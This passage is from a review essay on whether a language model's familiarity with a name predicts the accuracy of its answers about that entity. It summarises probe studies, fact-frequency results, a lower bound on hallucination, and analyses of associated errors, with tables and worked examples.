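The probe's predictions for entities it had not seen correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Wikipedia page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. Part of this gap may arise because a few enormous page-view counts can dominate an ordinary correlation. For biographies by Vicuna 13B, the logarithm of popularity reached 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66. The probe had the higher correlation in the other comparisons.

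This probe learned from correct and incorrect answers, whereas Brzezinka's learned from real and invented names. This probe's success shows that the activations at a name contain information about reliability, but that information could include more than familiarity.

Gottesman and Geva also ran an experiment that supports the frequency account more directly. For each of 20 entities, they separately trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity. The model's accuracy about the entity rose by 0.16 on average, and the score that the probe gave the entity's name rose by 0.18, although they had not retrained the probe.

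But for other entities, the extra training lowered accuracy while the probe's predictions stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities with this pattern. Their average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average prediction had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the name's representation from an intermediate layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. This brought average accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original value.

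The model still had the facts, but its later layers no longer produced them. A reading taken at the name can therefore miss a failure that occurs later in the computation. Gottesman and Geva chose these entities for the mismatch, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is.

### The frequency of a name and the frequency of a fact

A match report that mentions Lewandowski makes his name more familiar to the model but gives it no information about where he went to school. Whether the model answers correctly should depend on how often the name and the answer appear together in its training data.

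Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, could count such pairs because the training data of the OLMo models are public. They compared the counts with how simply a model represents a relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Suppose s is the representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the final representation from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the relation has a linear form, a single matrix W and a single vector b satisfy

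o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly every musician. To test this, Merullo and colleagues edited the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should predict "guitar" instead. They call the share of successful edits "causality".

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. In OLMo-7B, causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training. In OLMo-1B, this took about 4,000 joint appearances. This suggests larger models need less exposure, though the study covered only three models.

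The lower correlation for the subject alone fits the idea that exposure to a name helps less than exposure to the fact. But these figures are averages over whole relations, so they don't show what happens with an individual fact. A model can also answer correctly without a clearly linear representation of the relation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality for that relation was only 44% and a star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

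Kalai and colleagues also count facts rather than names. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from any pattern. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern birthdays mentioned only once, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern birthdays the corpus never mentioned. This way of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing.

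The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely and the share of such responses in the training distribution. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. With one million examples, the lower bound falls to about 8% minus δ.

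The theorem applies to each fact separately. A famous person's birthday is probably in the corpus, but other facts about that person can appear once or never, even if the name appears thousands of times. Familiarity and reliability can therefore differ even if frequency explains both.

The guarantee matters mainly for base models, since ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, but later training can increase it. All of Brzezinka's models have had such training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes how a model that is perfectly calibrated on rare facts may have to give some probability to statements it has never seen, which may be false. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier form of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, guarantees nothing once the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

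Missing facts also can't explain every error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced the bound, gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Yet models often invent references. Another possible cause is a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

### Recognition needs less information

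Limited storage would affect knowledge much more than recognition. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any language model.

Suppose a memory has to recognise the few names it has seen out of a million possible names, with false alarms for at most 1% of the others. Identifying one name among a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The memory only has to narrow the field to about 10,000 names, and identifying one of those would take another 13.3 bits. It therefore needs the difference, about 6.6 bits, for each name it has seen. This is log₂ 100, so the number of bits per name depends on the false-alarm rate and not on the total number of names.

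Recognition at this level takes about 7 bits per name. A fact with 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, so twenty such facts about one person take 200 bits.

| Bits available per name | Recognises the name? | Facts stored, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 0 |
| 50 | Yes | 4 |
| 207 | Yes | 20 |

All three memories recognise names equally well, but their answers would differ greatly. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would take only 6.6 more bits, which is less than it would take to store one more fact.

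A language model doesn't store names and facts separately like this. It may recognise a name through the facts it has learned about it, which would tie the two more closely. Many facts are also partly predictable and so take fewer than 10 bits. Still, the difference in storage makes it plausible that a small model such as Bielik-1.5B could recognise nearly every famous athlete but describe few of them correctly. This difference also fits Smith and colleagues' finding that recall improves with model size when exposure stays the same.

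### Easy and hard questions about the same person

Even a knowledgeable model answers some questions about a person correctly and others wrongly. In an example from Gottesman and Geva, Pythia 12B correctly answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington. In a biography it wrote of him, 74% of 35 claims were correct. One false claim was that he was educated at the College of William and Mary.

A score computed at Washington's name is the same whichever question follows. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge this limit, noting that a predicted accuracy of 55% for Napoleon isn't enough to determine whether the model can correctly name the military academy he attended.

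Dispersion at the prompt point could in principle do better, because by then the model has processed the whole question. Brzezinka's data can't show whether it does, since he asked only who or what something is and never compared an easy question with a hard one about the same person.

A model can also answer correctly without having learned anything about the entity. Merullo and colleagues excluded a relation that maps landmarks to continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would look fairly reliable even on landmarks that never appeared in its training data.

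Answers about a familiar entity can also be unreliable if the training text is wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors and that base models may reproduce them. If many texts repeated the same false claim about a famous footballer, his name would be familiar and the model might give the false answer every time. Neither a familiarity score nor a check for consistency between answers would detect the error. Later training reduces some such errors, including common misconceptions.

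### False answers about familiar names

Familiarity may sometimes cause an error when the "known answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues described misfire. If someone asks for an obscure detail of Lewandowski's childhood, his familiar name might activate these features and suppress the "I don't know" response even though the model never learned the detail. The model would then make up an answer. For an unfamiliar name, the features would stay inactive and the model would decline to answer. This mechanism requires a model that declines by default, so it is unlikely to explain errors by the Bielik models, which almost never decline.

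In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied false answers about familiar names more systematically. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears alongside Chicago. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can also lead the model to say he was born there, though he was born in Honolulu. If both answers come from the same association, the model's activations may look much the same.

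They took 12,293 questions of this form from Wikidata, gave them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted the wrong answers in three steps:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Block attention to the tokens of the name and measure how much the probabilities change.
3. Compare the change with the average change for correct answers. If it is larger, the error is "associated", meaning that it depends strongly on the name. Otherwise it is "unassociated".

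LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested how well several detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
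| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views had an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors in LLaMA but did no better than guessing for associated ones. The probes did slightly better than page views on associated errors, but not well enough to be reliable. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

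The activations support this. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token representations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The questions have similar wording, so their representations apparently stay close together unless enough information about the name reaches the last token to make them differ.

Some of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors comes from how the errors were sorted. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so a strong flow of information from the name is expected in these errors. They acknowledge this and note that directly changing the representations of the name and the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the activations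 do contain some information about truth.

They also trained LLaMA to refuse. One version used 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors only to 33%.

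### Familiar and unfamiliar fictions

A reliable model should also keep to a correct answer when irrelevant text precedes the question. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in 21 models. They asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after adding 100 statements about things that don't exist.

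Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used synthetic names, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates. The table shows the median retraction rate, the share of true statements that a model accepted at first but no longer accepted after the additions.

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
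|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements caused more retractions by the models than familiar fiction did. The pattern was weaker for a third set of statements, about medical treatments. A change from "true" to "neither" counted as a retraction, so a long run of meaningless claims may simply have made the models more likely to choose "neither".

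Dies and colleagues also repeated the test with linear probes, labelling the statements as true when training the probe instead of adding them to the prompt. Retraction rates stayed below 0.08 in all three subjects. The activations still separated true statements from the rest, even though the models' answers had been easy to change.

These results concern the familiarity of the added text, not of the city in the question, so they don't show that a model is more reliable about familiar names. One smaller finding is more relevant. In 15 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included some about rare or obscure concepts. This finding is only exploratory, because a Claude model proposed the themes and the study doesn't compare how often rare and common concepts led to retractions.

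Dies and colleagues also ranked the kinds of statement by the probability the models assigned to their final words, as a rough measure of familiarity. True statements ranked highest on average, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. The false statements paired real things incorrectly, for example by placing the Indonesian city of Palembang in the Dominican Republic. This measure of familiarity is somewhat related to truth, but it depends heavily on whether the things mentioned are real.

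### How the two cases fit together

Cheang and colleagues' results show how familiarity can predict errors well across a mixed list of names but poorly among famous ones. They divided their questions into three bands by page views, and LLaMA answered 5% correctly in the lowest band and 52% in the highest.

Suppose we take 100 answers from each of these two bands and score them by popularity alone, as the earlier fame detector does, giving 0 to answers in the lowest band and 1 to those in the highest.

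| Answers | Right | Wrong | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band only | 5 | 95 | 0.50 |
| Highest band only | 52 | 48 | 0.50 |
| Both bands | 57 | 143 | 0.79 |

In the combined set, the right answer has the higher score in 4,940 of the 8,151 pairs and the same score in 2,971. This gives an AUROC of 0.79, although the score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either band.

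A real familiarity score also varies within a band, so it needn't fall to 0.5 there. In a pilot that used the famous and obscure names from his first study, Brzezinka found an average correlation of 0.75 between familiarity and page views across six models. Some correlation remained among the famous names alone, so familiarity may predict some of the errors about famous people where they differ in how often they appeared in training. It should be least useful for comparing questions about the same person, because the name is equally familiar in each.

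The kind of error also changes with popularity. In the lowest band, 95 of every 100 answers were wrong, and only 1 of those 95 was associated with the name. In the highest band, 48 of every 100 were wrong, and 14 of those 48 (29%) were associated with the name. A detector would therefore miss a larger share of the errors about popular names.

The other 34 wrong answers in the highest band were unassociated, meaning the model made relatively little use of the name even though the person was popular. A measurement at the prompt point might catch some of these by detecting that the model has retrieved little about the person, even if the name is familiar.
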